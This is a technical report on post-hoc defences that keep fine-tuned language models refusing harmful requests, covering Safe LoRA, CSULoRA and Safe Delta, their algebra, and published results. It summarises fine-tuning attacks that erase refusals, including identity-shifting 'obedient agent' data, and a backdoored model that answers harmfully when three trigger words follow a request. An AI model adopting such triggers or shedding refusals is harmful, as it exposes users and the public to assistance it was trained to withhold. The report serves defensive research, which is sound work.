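# Projection and constraint defences for safe fine-tuning: Safe LoRA, Safe Delta and their limits under longer training

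## Why fine-tuning weakens safety training, and where a provider can intervene

Fine-tuning adapts a trained language model to a narrower job by training it further on examples of that job. It can also make the model stop refusing harmful requests, sometimes even when all the examples are harmless. Projection and constraint defences try to prevent this by limiting the change to the model's weights. *Safe LoRA* (Hsu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) projects the finished change onto a chosen set of directions. Safe Delta keeps only part of the change, and other methods restrict each training step.

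Developers train a chat model in two rounds before a user fine-tunes it. They first pretrain a base model to predict the next word across a very large body of text. They then train it on example dialogues and on human preferences between answers, which produces a model that follows instructions and refuses requests for things like malware. In this report, "aligned model" means the model after this second round. The user's fine-tuning is a third round, usually much shorter.

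Nothing in the third round protects the second. With θ for the aligned model's weights, the user's training looks for a change Δθ that minimises

Σᵢ −log p(aᵢ | sᵢ, uᵢ; θ + Δθ),

where sᵢ is the system prompt (the standing instructions) of example i, uᵢ the user's message and aᵢ the desired answer. The sum runs over the user's examples only. If some change in the weights improves answers about mortgage products and also weakens refusal, the objective registers the improvement and ignores the loss.

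That explains why refusal is unprotected, but not why fine-tuning weakens it so easily. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, suggested two possible explanations. New training may overwrite the old, or helpfulness and harmlessness may conflict, so that data rewarding compliance weakens refusal. Later papers often attribute refusal to a small set of weight directions, called a safety subspace, which ordinary task training happens to disturb. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, summarise that account and note that it is contested. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) attributes the failure to an output-side routing mechanism. Projection defences depend on some version of the subspace account.

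### The update and its geometry

For one weight matrix, the update ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the aligned one. Full fine-tuning can move every entry. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, introduced a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation, which freezes the original matrix W and learns the update as a product of two thin matrices:

W + ΔW = W + BA.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B is d by r and A is r by k, with the rank r far smaller than d or k. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and r = 8, A and B together contain 65,536 numbers, against nearly 16.8 million in W. B starts at zero, so training starts from the original model. A constant, α/r, scales the product BA. After training, anyone with the weights can add the scaled product to W and serve the merged model with no more computation than the original.

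LoRA's low rank limits how many independent directions the weight update can use, but not which directions those are or how far the weights move along them. LoRA alone therefore does not ensure that the model will keep refusing harmful requests.

The Frobenius norm measures the size of a matrix as the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two matrices. It is the sum of the products of their matching entries, divided by the product of their norms. It equals 1 when the matrices point the same way and 0 when they are orthogonal. Projecting a matrix onto a subspace keeps the part that lies inside the subspace and removes the rest.

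A rank-1 update to a 2 by 2 matrix shows all three. Let B be the column (3, 4) and A the row (1, 0). Then BA has rows (3, 0) and (4, 0), and its norm is √(9 + 16) = 5. Suppose the subspace contains only the first output coordinate. Projecting onto it keeps the first row and sets the second to zero, which leaves a matrix of norm 3. The cosine between the original and projected updates is 9 / (5 × 3) = 0.6. For an exact projection like this, the cosine always equals the ratio of the norms, here 3/5, so a low cosine means that most of the update lay outside the subspace.

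Some defences keep only the part of the update that lies inside a subspace. Others protect the subspace by keeping only the part outside it, which has norm 4 in this example. Both approaches shorten the update as well as changing its direction, so a gain in safety could come from the shortening alone. Hsu and colleagues derive their subspace from the difference between the aligned and base weights, and project only the layers where the cosine falls below a threshold.

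### The 2023 finding and its replications

Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two aligned models, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo through its public service and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat using its released weights. They tested each model on 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 score the answers from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of requests that drew the worst score before and after fine-tuning. An epoch is one pass through the training data. The starting values differ between rows because the tests used different system prompts.

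| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples, 5 epochs | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 "obedient agent" examples, 10 epochs | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 68.2% |
| Alpaca (general instructions), 1 epoch | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions), 1 epoch | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

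The ten-example attack cost less than $0.20 on GPT-3.5 Turbo and took five gradient steps on Llama-2. The "obedient agent" examples contain no harmful content, but they teach the model a new identity that puts obedience first, and that alone undid most of the refusal. Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, public datasets that many ordinary users train on, did less damage but still weakened safety in both models. A higher learning rate and smaller batches generally made the damage worse.

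Hsu and colleagues replicated the harmful-data result using LoRA of rank 8 on two attention matrices per layer. Fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples raised Llama-2-7B-Chat's average score from 1.058 to 4.66. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's score rose from 1.097 to 4.637, though it needed a larger learning rate.

Results with harmless data are less consistent. Hsu and colleagues found that fine-tuning on Alpaca raised Llama-2's harmfulness score to 2.25. For Llama-3, at a learning rate suited to the task, it raised the share of harmful requests answered by only about 3 percentage points. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that ordinary LoRA training on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially reduced safety in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, though less than training on harmful data did.

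*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* reports a broader test that found a milder effect. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) trained four small Llama and Qwen chat models on five harmless datasets, each with four LoRA settings. Safety generally fell in the first two epochs and then improved. Both 8-billion-parameter models ended about as safe as they started, and only the smallest model, Llama-3.2-1B, ended with a higher average rate of harmful answers. This test and *RefusalGuard* both used GSM8K and Llama-3.1-8B, so the choice of task can't explain the whole difference in results. Harmless data seems to weaken refusal sometimes, by an amount that depends on the model, the training recipe and the scorer. A provider therefore can't assume or rule out a loss of safety on a given job.

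### Three kinds of user, two settings

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own discharge summaries has harmless data and doesn't want the model to stop refusing harmful requests. It would accept almost any defence as long as the model still wrote good summaries.

A company that trains on scraped customer chats may have harmful exchanges in the data without knowing it. Hsu and colleagues built a similar mixture from 1,000 dialogue summaries and 100 harmful examples, which made up about 9% of the total. They framed it as an attack, but the training run would look the same if the harmful examples were there by accident. After training on the mixture, Llama-2 answered 45.45% of harmful test requests, compared with 9.70% after training on the summaries alone. The task score would not have revealed this change, because the model's summaries were no worse. They scored 50.66% on ROUGE-1, a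 measure of word overlap with a reference summary, compared with 49.57% after training without the harmful examples.

A user who intends harm chooses data to defeat whatever check is in place, and may know how the defence works. Hsu and colleagues concede that such a user might find a way round Safe LoRA. A defence's success with the hospital or the company is therefore weak evidence that it would stop such a user.

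Who holds the weights also affects what a defence can enforce. In a fine-tuning service, the user uploads data and the provider runs the training. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, they could choose only the data and the number of epochs. The provider keeps the finished weights and can edit them before anyone queries the model. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2024) nonetheless warned that such services bring the risk of closed models closer to that of open ones.

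With released weights, the user runs the training and can leave the projection out. The methods covered here can therefore guard against an unwilling user only when the provider runs the fine-tuning as a service. A developer who fine-tunes released weights and wants to preserve the model's refusals can still apply the defence.

### Before, during and after the user's training

A provider can first intervene before the fine-tuning job starts, by trying to make the model's alignment harder to undo or by screening the user's data. In tests by Qi and colleagues, OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 17 of 100 harmful instructions and 21 of the 100 matching answers. A GPT-4 judge did better, catching all 100 pairs, but it passed the "obedient agent" examples. A dataset like Alpaca also contains nothing harmful for a filter to find.

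During training, the provider can mix in examples of refusal. When Qi and colleagues added 100 of these to 100 harmful examples, the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that received the worst score fell from 91.8% to 23.0%, compared with 1.8% for the untouched model. With Alpaca as the training data, adding 1,000 refusal examples reduced the share less, from 31.8% to 22.1%. Training-time constraints instead restrict the gradient or the weights at each step. As Seth and colleagues point out, they replace the user's trainer and need the fine-tuning data, so only whoever runs the job can use them.

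After training, the provider can edit the finished update, which is called post-hoc repair. According to Seth and colleagues, the simpler methods require the fine-tuned weights and two reference models, the aligned one and the base. The edit takes seconds and involves no further training. The provider can also test the finished model and withhold it if it fails, though a test can miss behaviour that its prompts don't trigger. Qi and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse harmful requests unless three nonsense words followed them. The model's answers received the worst score on 4.2% of harmful requests without the trigger and 63.3% of those with it. Finally, while the model is answering users, the provider can steer its internal activations without changing the weights.

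OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, as of June 2026, says the company tests each finished model in 13 safety categories and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning platform and has closed it to new users. Microsoft's 2025 page *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes screening the training data, then testing the model before release. Neither page mentions projection or any other constraint on the weights, though both companies may do more than they publish.

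### What the measures count

The refusal rate is the share of harmful test requests that the model explicitly refuses. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share counted as answered, but papers count this differently. Hsu and colleagues count an attack as successful if the response contains no phrases typical of refusal, so their ASR is one minus the refusal rate. *When Safety Routing Breaks* counts only responses that a judge model rates unsafe. A vague or evasive reply that neither refuses nor helps can therefore count as a successful attack under the first rule but not under the second.

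The harmfulness score rates how harmful an answer is from 1 to 5. In the rubric of Qi and colleagues, 1 means the model declines or redirects the request, 3 means it engages without proper caution but doesn't fully serve the harmful aim, and 5 means it does what the user asked. Papers report the average score over all requests, or the share that scored 5, which Qi and colleagues call the harmfulness rate.

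ASR and average harmfulness can differ sharply in how unsafe they make a model look. Hsu and colleagues report an ASR of 86.67% and an average harmfulness score of 2.25 for Llama-2 after Alpaca training. Since no response can score below 1, the responses counted as successful attacks must have averaged about 2.4 at most. Most responses no longer contained refusal phrases, but the typical answer was well short of full compliance. Judged by ASR alone, this model looks nearly as unsafe as the one trained on purely harmful data, which had an ASR of 95.76% and an average score of 4.66.

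None of these measures penalises a model that refuses everything, so over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, needs its own test. Seth and colleagues use OR-Bench Hard-1k, a set of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, and report the refusal rate on it separately so that indiscriminate refusal cannot raise the safety figure.

The remaining check is task performance, measured by accuracy for mathematics, ROUGE-1 for summaries, or MT-Bench for general answers, which GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. Without this check, the best defence would be to discard the whole fine-tuning update. That restores the aligned model's refusals exactly, but it also lowers Llama-2's ROUGE-1 score on summaries from about 50% to the 34% it had before fine-tuning.

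## Projecting the finished update: Safe LoRA

Safe LoRA repairs a model after fine-tuning. It is based on the idea that the difference in weights between a chat model and its base model shows what alignment training changed. Hsu and colleagues hypothesise that fine-tuning weakens refusal when it moves the weights in directions that depart from this difference, so they edit the matrices where the departure looks largest, using no safety examples.

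### The procedure

Hsu and colleagues treat each weight matrix that has a LoRA update separately. They call these matrices layers, although each of Llama-2-7B's 32 layers contains two of them under their settings, which makes 64 in all. For one matrix, the steps are:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's. The result is the alignment matrix, V = W_aligned − W_base.
2. Build a square matrix C from V. This is the projection operator.
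3. Multiply the update by C, and compute the cosine similarity between ΔW and CΔW.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with CΔW. Otherwise keep ΔW as it is.

Instead of setting τ, the provider can pick a number K and replace the K updates whose cosines are lowest. In a LoRA adapter, C(BA) = (CB)A, so only B changes and the rank doesn't grow. The same steps work after full fine-tuning, where ΔW is the fine-tuned matrix minus the aligned one. The program can keep the alignment matrices on disk and load them onto the GPU one at a time.

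In step 1, Hsu and colleagues also tried subtracting the weights of a model that had stopped refusing after harmful fine-tuning, instead of the base model's weights. The defended model's harmfulness scores were almost the same either way. They therefore use the base and chat weights that most open-weight developers publish, so nobody has to train a harmful model first.

There are two versions of the operator. The exact one is the textbook formula for projecting onto the column space of V, meaning everything that combinations of V's columns can produce:

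Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The fast one leaves out the inverse and divides by the Frobenius norm:

C = VVᵀ / ‖V‖.

Building the fast operator took 0.0086 seconds on an Nvidia H100, and building the exact one took 2.17 seconds, about 250 times as long. If those times are for one matrix, as the paper's wording suggests, building the exact operator for all 64 matrices of Llama-2 would take a little over two minutes, a small addition to the time a fine-tuning job takes.

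The fast operator also scored slightly better. Llama-2 trained on 100 harmful examples had an average harmfulness of 1.055 and an MT-Bench score of 6.34 with the fast operator, compared with 1.18 and 5.96 with the exact one. After training on Alpaca, the results were nearly the same, at 1.05 and 6.35 with the fast operator and 1.06 and 6.3 with the exact one. Hsu and colleagues use the fast operator in their main experiments.

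### What the fast operator does to an update

Hsu and colleagues describe the fast operator as an approximation of the exact one. A 2 by 2 example shows how different the two can be. The example and the conclusions drawn from it here are derived from the formulas, and Hsu and colleagues do not report them.

Let V = diag(3, 1), the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Let ΔW have first column (0.1, 0.1) and second column zero, so that its norm is 0.141. Then VVᵀ = diag(9, 1) and ‖V‖ = √10 ≈ 3.16, which gives

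C ≈ diag(2.85, 0.32), and CΔW has first column (0.285, 0.032).

The norm of CΔW is 0.286, and its cosine with ΔW is 0.78. The fast operator C has doubled the length of the update, so it cannot be an orthogonal projection, because those never increase length.

If V is ten times smaller, diag(0.3, 0.1), then C is also ten times smaller. The first column of CΔW becomes (0.0285, 0.0032), with norm 0.029, about a fifth of the original update's. The cosine is still 0.78, because scaling a matrix doesn't change its direction. The threshold test therefore gives the same result for both versions of V, but if it triggers, the edit doubles the update's length with the larger V and reduces it by four fifths with the smaller one.

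If V is square and invertible, the exact operator V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ = V V⁻¹ (Vᵀ)⁻¹ Vᵀ is the identity matrix, because the columns of V span the whole space. Projection then leaves the update unchanged, so the cosine is always 1 and no threshold up to 1 triggers an edit. V will usually be invertible for the attention matrices of Llama-2-7B, which are square, because the difference between two trained matrices will rarely be exactly singular.

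When V is invertible, no part of the update lies outside V's column space, so Safe LoRA has nothing to remove and any protection must come from how C rescales the update. Let σᵢ be the singular values of V, the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. C multiplies the part of ΔW along the i-th principal output direction by σᵢ²/‖V‖. Directions that alignment training changed a lot therefore gain weight relative to those it changed little, and the size of V sets the overall scale.

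None of these factors can exceed the largest singular value, σ₁. If alignment training moved a matrix only slightly, so that σ₁ is well below 1, the fast operator shrinks every part of the update, and replacing ΔW with CΔW nearly deletes it. A provider can check this in advance by computing σ₁²/‖V‖ for each matrix. Separating the effect of the shrinkage from that of the chosen direction requires a further control. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares a Safe LoRA-style projection with a size-matched control.

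The reported scores for the exact operator are inconsistent with this algebra. An identity operator would have left Llama-2's harmfulness at the undefended 4.66, but Hsu and colleagues report 1.18. Either some of the alignment matrices were singular, in which case the formula is undefined, or the computed operator differed from the true one. Rounding error could cause such a difference if some singular values of V are tiny, and so could a numerical routine that discards the smallest ones. With such a routine, a cut-off that doesn't appear in the formula would determine which directions count as safe.

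Despite its description, the cosine test can pass an update that lies entirely in the direction that alignment training changed least. For example, with V = diag(3, 1), C only rescales an update with first column (0, 0.1), so the cosine is 1. The cosine falls only when the update is spread over directions that C scales by very different factors. For this V, no update can have a cosine below 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 would never trigger. Real alignment matrices have a much wider range of singular values and allow far lower cosines, but the typical cosine still depends on V as well as on the update. The cosine doesn't depend on the update's length, so longer training can change the test's result only by changing the update's direction.

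### The 2024 experiments

Hsu and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-2-7B-Chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with rank-8 adapters on the query and value matrices. They trained Llama-2 for 5 epochs on every dataset, with a batch size of 5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵. They trained Llama-3 at higher learning rates, for 5 epochs on the harmful examples and 3 on the dialogue summaries.

Five epochs comes to about 100 steps on 100 harmful examples, 1,100 on the dialogue mixture and 50,000 on Alpaca. The paper does not test different numbers of epochs on the same dataset.

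The table shows the results without a defence and with Safe LoRA. The task score is ROUGE-1 for dialogue summaries and MT-Bench for everything else.

| Model and fine-tuning data | Matrices projected | ASR | Average harmfulness | Task score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2, 100 harmful examples | all | 95.76% → 3.03% | 4.66 → 1.055 | 4.54 → 6.34 |
| Llama-2, same data, full fine-tuning | not stated | 95.45% → 3.03% | 4.71 → 1.05 | 4.33 → 6.40 |
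| Llama-2, dialogues and 100 harmful | 7 of 64 | 45.45% → 8.79% | 2.63 → 1.297 | 50.66% → 49.79% |
| Llama-2, dialogues only | 7 of 64 | 9.70% → 3.94% | 1.27 → 1.061 | 49.57% → 50.96% |
| Llama-2, Alpaca | not stated | 86.67% → 6.67% | 2.25 → 1.09 | 5.06 → 5.62 |
| Llama-3, 100 harmful examples | all | 94.85% → 6.36% | 4.637 → 1.10 | 5.85 → 5.05 |
| Llama-3, dialogues and 100 harmful | about 35% | 20.61% → 10.30% | 1.65 → 1.268 | 49.37% → 49.04% |

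The results on purely harmful data are the most dramatic but probably the least informative. Before any fine-tuning, Llama-2 had an ASR of 3.03%, an average harmfulness of 1.058 and an MT-Bench score of 6.31. Safe LoRA returned it almost exactly to those values, including after full fine-tuning. Llama-3 also returned to about where it had started, even on MT-Bench, where harmful fine-tuning had raised its score. Discarding the update would have given nearly the same results, and the data contained nothing worth learning, so these tests can't show whether Safe LoRA removes only the harmful part of an update or nearly all of it.

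The dialogue mixture is a better test because the update also contains something useful. Deleting the whole update would have lowered Llama-2's ROUGE-1 score by about 16 points, whereas Safe LoRA lowered it by less than one point and still removed most of the rise in ASR. Safe LoRA left 57 of the 64 updates unchanged, and these were evidently enough for the task. The test doesn't show whether the other seven needed projecting, or whether setting them to zero would have worked as well.

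On Llama-3 the gain was smaller, partly because the attack had done less damage. When the dialogue data contained no harmful examples, Safe LoRA lowered Llama-3's ASR only from 7.27% to 6.97%, and its ROUGE-1 score fell from 49.04% to 47.64%. A user with harmless data, like the hospital with its discharge summaries, would have lost a little task performance for almost no improvement in safety. The ROUGE scores come from only 200 test dialogues, though, and Llama-2's rose by about as much in the matching test, so a difference this small may be noise.

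Gemma was harder to protect. Training on the dialogue mixture raised its ASR to 93.33%, and Safe LoRA reduced it only to 32.42%, with a loss of more than three ROUGE-1 points.

The Alpaca result is the main evidence for damage from harmless data. Hsu and colleagues report two sets of scores for the fast operator on this data. Its MT-Bench score is 5.62 in the main result and 6.35 in the comparison of the two operators, which is very close to the untouched model's 6.31. They may have projected more matrices in the second case, but they give no threshold for either, so a reader can't tell how much of the Alpaca training survived.

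The Safe LoRA paper computes ASR using a list of refusal phrases that includes "illegal" and "Hello!", so a harmful answer containing either would count as a refusal. But the harmfulness scores that GPT-4 assigned also fell in the same tests, so the phrase list can't account for the whole improvement.

Two other defences served as comparisons. SafeInstr mixes examples of safe answers into the user's training data. Backdoor Enhanced Alignment also adds safe examples but ties the safe behaviour to a secret trigger, which the provider adds to prompts when the model is in use. On the dialogue mixture, SafeInstr came close to Safe LoRA with Llama-2 (an ASR of 10.30% against 8.79%) and did better with Llama-3 (8.48% against 10.30%). On Alpaca, ASR was 80% with SafeInstr and 83.33% with Backdoor Enhanced Alignment. But in every experiment Hsu and colleagues set the number of added safety examples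 at 10% of the harmful set, which is ten examples against about 50,000 in Alpaca. They acknowledge that both defences need enough safety examples to work, and the Alpaca results mainly confirm this.

### Choosing the threshold

For the dialogue mixture, Hsu and colleagues set τ at 0.35, and seven of Llama-2's 64 updates (11%) fell below it. They chose this threshold by plotting harmfulness and ROUGE-1 against the number of projected matrices. Projecting more matrices generally lowered the task score, but projecting about 11% achieved most of the safety gain and lowered the score by less than two points. So few edits were enough because only a few matrices had notably low cosines. They say that harmfulness drops by more than 2 at this point, but the scores in the table above imply a drop of about 1.3.

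Llama-3 needed about 35%, or some 22 matrices. Hsu and colleagues attribute this to weaker alignment: if the chat model is less safe, the difference between it and its base model is a poorer guide to safety, and more of the update needs correcting. Llama-3 did start with a slightly higher ASR than Llama-2. But removing its refusals with the same harmful examples took a learning rate 20 times as high, which is hard to reconcile with weaker alignment. The two dialogue runs also differed in learning rate, batch size and number of epochs, and the alignment matrices themselves may differ in size and shape. With so many differences, a provider can't use the 11% and 35% figures to decide how many matrices to project in a third model.

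For the purely harmful data, Hsu and colleagues used a different measure to decide to project every matrix. They computed 1/(1 + ‖CΔW − ΔW‖) for each matrix and combined the results into a similarity score for the whole update. On Llama-2 the score was 0.80 for Alpaca, 0.73 for the dialogue mixture and 0.45 for the harmful examples. They take the low value as a sign that the model had trained in an unsafe direction. But doubling an update lowers the score without changing the direction, because it doubles the distance between CΔW and ΔW. They also don't state a score at which a provider should switch from projecting a few matrices to projecting them all. In further tests they projected more matrices as the share of harmful examples rose, but a provider usually doesn't know that share.

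Later users of the method have settled on very different thresholds:

- Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, used 0.5, the default in the released code. They also looked at 0.35 and found that it projected very few matrices and made almost no difference.
- *SafeMERGE* (2025) describes a search between 0.1 and 1.0 for each of four Llama and Qwen models.
- *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026) reports thresholds of 0.85 and 0.95 for adapters on Mistral-7B.

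The derivation above would predict this spread, since the typical cosine depends on the singular values of V, which differ between models. A threshold from one model is therefore a poor starting point for another. Choosing K directly avoids the problem of scale, but the provider still has to try several values and measure refusal and task performance at each.

### What the method assumes

Safe LoRA needs a base model and an aligned model with matrices of the same shape. A company that fine-tunes its own models has both, but someone working with a released chat model may lack the base model because the developer kept it private.

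The method also assumes that V represents safety. V contains every change between the base and the chat model, including those that taught it to follow instructions and hold a conversation, as Hsu and colleagues acknowledge. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues, who build on the same matrix, call it a proxy that may be noisy, incomplete or entangled with other things the model learned. An update that improves instruction-following could therefore match V closely without being safe.

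The earlier finding that a base model and a harmfully trained model give similar results is weak evidence for this assumption, because that test used an update trained purely on harmful examples. If both operators mostly shrink the update, both will give low harmfulness scores whatever V represents. *SafeMERGE* offers slightly better evidence from Qwen-2. Building the safety subspace with the base model or with a model tuned on 500 safety examples gave mostly identical projections, differing mainly in the scale of τ. This suggests that the choice of reference model may not matter much for which updates get projected, but it doesn't show that the subspace represents safety.

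Even with a perfect V, Safe LoRA can only move a model back towards the aligned model, so the aligned model must already be safe. *Dialectics of Alignment* reports poor results with Mistral-7B-Instruct as the aligned model. With Zephyr-7B, another chat model, used instead, Safe LoRA raised safety scores in four domains, but only from 9–21 to 24–32.

*Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, 2026) reports measurements that point to one likely reason. Before any fine-tuning, Mistral-7B-Instruct complied with 52.1% of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard test set. Llama-3-8B-Instruct complied with only 5.8%, but it refused 72.4% of the harmless prompts from OR-Bench Hard. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado point out that staying close to the starting model can preserve harmful compliance in Mistral and over-refusal in Llama. The same applies to a projection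 that pulls a model back towards its starting point.

The last assumption is that harmful changes produce a low cosine. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues tested it on two newer models, using 19,000 instruction-following examples and 1,000 unsafe ones. They trained for 3 epochs with LoRA of rank 16 on four attention matrices per layer, and left the threshold τ at 0.5. On Gemma-3-4B, Safe LoRA cut ASR from 48.85% to 4.04% and slightly improved the task score. On Llama-3.2-3B, ASR was 62.12% with Safe LoRA and 60.58% without it. The task score fell by two points, so the edit did change the model. It may have changed the wrong matrices, or rescaled the right ones without removing the harm. They didn't tune τ, and a higher value might have helped. A provider who had seen only the Gemma result would have expected the same setting to work on Llama.

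### CSULoRA, a softer version

Marchenko Breneur and colleagues designed CSULoRA (Closest Safe Update LoRA) to avoid both the threshold and the all-or-nothing choice for each matrix. It starts from the same V but keeps only its strongest directions, enough to account for 95% of its energy (the squared Frobenius norm). Doing this on both the output and input sides of the matrix gives two true orthogonal projectors, P_L and P_R.

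The projectors split each update into four blocks. The first, P_L ΔW P_R, lies inside the retained directions on both sides. Two more lie inside on one side only, and the last lies outside on both. CSULoRA keeps the first block unchanged and looks for the matrix X that minimises

½‖X − ΔW‖² + ½ Σ_b λ_b ‖X_b‖²,

where the sum runs over the other three blocks. The first term keeps X close to the user's update, and the second penalises whatever lies outside the retained directions. The blocks are orthogonal, so each has its own solution, X_b = ΔW_b/(1 + λ_b). With E_b for the energy of a block, E_in for that of the first block and E for the whole update, the penalty is

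λ_b = E_b/(E_in + 0.05E).

A block that is small compared with the first one barely changes, while a block that dominates the update shrinks a lot. No block shrinks to less than 1/21 (about 5%) of its length, because λ_b can't exceed 20. The result can have a higher rank than the original adapter, so a final step replaces it with the closest matrix of rank r.

The 2 by 2 example shows how CSULoRA differs from Safe LoRA. With V = diag(3, 1), the stronger direction holds only 90% of the energy, so CSULoRA keeps both directions and leaves the update unchanged. With V = diag(30, 1), it keeps only the first direction. The update with first column (0.1, 0.1) then has equal energy inside and outside that direction, which gives λ_b = 0.91, and the column becomes (0.1, 0.052). A hard projection onto the same direction would give (0.1, 0). Making V ten times smaller doesn't change the result, because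 the projectors depend only on V's directions and the relative size of its singular values. CSULoRA therefore avoids the fast operator's scale problem.

In the test described above, CSULoRA reduced ASR on Llama-3.2-3B from 60.58% to 1.73%. The instruction-following score fell from 82.96% to 79.20%. It was 73.57% before fine-tuning, so the model kept about 60% of its gain. On Gemma-3-4B, ASR fell from 48.85% to 1.35% and the task score rose from 84.42% to 85.78%.

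Marchenko Breneur and colleagues conclude that soft shrinkage is more reliable than hard projection in the settings they tested. But CSULoRA also works on both sides of the matrix, uses true projectors and edits every update without a cosine test, and any of these differences, rather than the softness, could explain its better result on Llama. They tested only two small models with one random seed, and judged whether attacks succeeded by searching for refusal phrases. In both models, ASR ended slightly below that of the untouched aligned model. This could mean better safety or more refusal of all requests, but they did not test for over-refusal.

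## Choosing which weight changes to keep: Safe Delta and selective repair

For each weight matrix, Safe LoRA either projects the whole update or leaves it unchanged. If only a few of the changes inside a matrix are harmful, projecting the whole update can also alter the harmless ones. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Delta*, select among the individual changes instead. They consider a fine-tuning service whose users upload datasets of very different sizes and kinds, and argue that existing defences often sacrifice either safety or task performance on such data.

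Safe Delta is applied after fine-tuning. It estimates how much the weight changes have reduced safety, then keeps the ones that give the most task performance while holding the total safety loss within a limit. Finally, it adds a further weight change, which Lu and colleagues call a safety compensation vector, to offset some of the remaining loss.

### The selection problem

The formula for the objective here puts that description directly into symbols. The formula for safety loss is the standard estimate from research on pruning, which means deleting weights from a network with as little damage as possible. Lu and colleagues' estimator may differ in its details.

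Let δᵢ be the change that fine-tuning made to weight i, gᵢ the task performance gained by keeping it, and sᵢ the safety lost by keeping it. Let mᵢ be 1 if the provider keeps the change and 0 if the weight goes back to its value in the aligned model. With ε for the limit, the problem is to

maximise Σᵢ mᵢgᵢ subject to Σᵢ mᵢsᵢ ≤ ε.

This is the knapsack problem, in which someone packs the most valuable load that a bag can carry. The usual shortcut is to rank the items by value per unit of weight, here gᵢ/sᵢ, and take them in that order until the bag is full. Suppose fine-tuning made four changes and the limit is 5:

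| Change | Gain | Safety cost | Gain per unit of cost | Total cost if kept | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 4 | 1 | 4.0 | 1 | keep |
| A | 6 | 2 | 3.0 | 3 | keep |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 5 | keep |
| B | 5 | 5 | 1.0 | 10 | undo |

The provider keeps C, A and D, for a total gain of 13 out of a possible 18, with half the safety damage of the full update. It drops B, which has the second-largest gain, because keeping B would use up the whole limit. With a limit of 3, it would drop D too. Choosing items in order of their ratio doesn't always find the best set, but the error is small when each item uses only a tiny part of the limit, as one weight among millions does.

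### Estimating the loss and compensating for it

To estimate sᵢ, the provider needs examples of the behaviour to protect, such as harmful requests paired with refusals. Let L be the model's average loss on those examples. The aligned model already fits them well, so L is close to a minimum there and its slope is close to zero. What remains is the curvature, which the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives, describes:

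L(W + δ) − L(W) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ.

For one change considered alone, this gives sᵢ = ½Hᵢᵢδᵢ², which is large if the change is large or if the loss is sharply curved in that direction.

The full Hessian for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix would have about 280 trillion entries. Pruning methods usually avoid computing it by measuring how much a change disturbs the layer's outputs on the examples. If the columns of X are the layer's inputs, the Hessian for each row of weights is then XXᵀ, which is only 4,096 by 4,096. Computing XXᵀ requires only forward passes through the model, with no training.

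Adding up separate costs leaves out how the changes interact. Suppose H for two weights has 2 in each diagonal entry and 1 in each off-diagonal entry. Changing either weight alone by 0.2 has a cost of 0.04, so the separate costs add up to 0.08. The formula with the full H gives 0.12 if both weights increase by 0.2, and 0.04 if one increases and the other decreases by that amount. The sum is therefore a third too low in the first case and twice the correct value in the second.

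The same interaction makes compensation possible. Suppose the provider keeps the change of 0.2 to the first weight and undoes the change to the second. The cost is 0.04. Moving the second weight by −0.1 instead of leaving it at its aligned value lowers the cost to 0.03. In general, the best adjustment to weight j for a retained change δᵢ is

δᵢ [H⁻¹]ⱼᵢ / [H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ,

and the loss that remains is δᵢ²/(2[H⁻¹]ᵢᵢ). If the weights don't interact, the adjustment is zero and compensation achieves nothing. The adjustment may also interfere with the user's task, because the formula considers only the safety examples.

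The gain gᵢ also has to be estimated. A simple choice is δᵢ², which favours staying close to the fine-tuned model and requires none of the user's data. With the one-at-a-time estimate of sᵢ above, gᵢ/sᵢ then equals 2/Hᵢᵢ, so the ranking depends only on the curvature and not on the size of each change. Size still affects how many changes can be kept, because a larger update reaches the limit sooner.

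### What Safe Delta claims and assumes

Lu and colleagues tested Safe Delta on four datasets under varying settings. They report that it preserved safety throughout and did not affect the performance gains from harmless data.

The second half of that claim is more surprising, because undoing B in the example above removed 5 units of gain. Safe Delta can keep the gains intact only if the changes it undoes contributed almost nothing to the task, so useful and harmful changes must fall mostly on different weights. The Safe LoRA results make this plausible for some data, since Llama-2 could still summarise dialogues after Hsu and colleagues projected seven of its 64 matrices. It is less plausible when the useful changes also make the model more compliant, as when training a customer-service model to be more accommodating.

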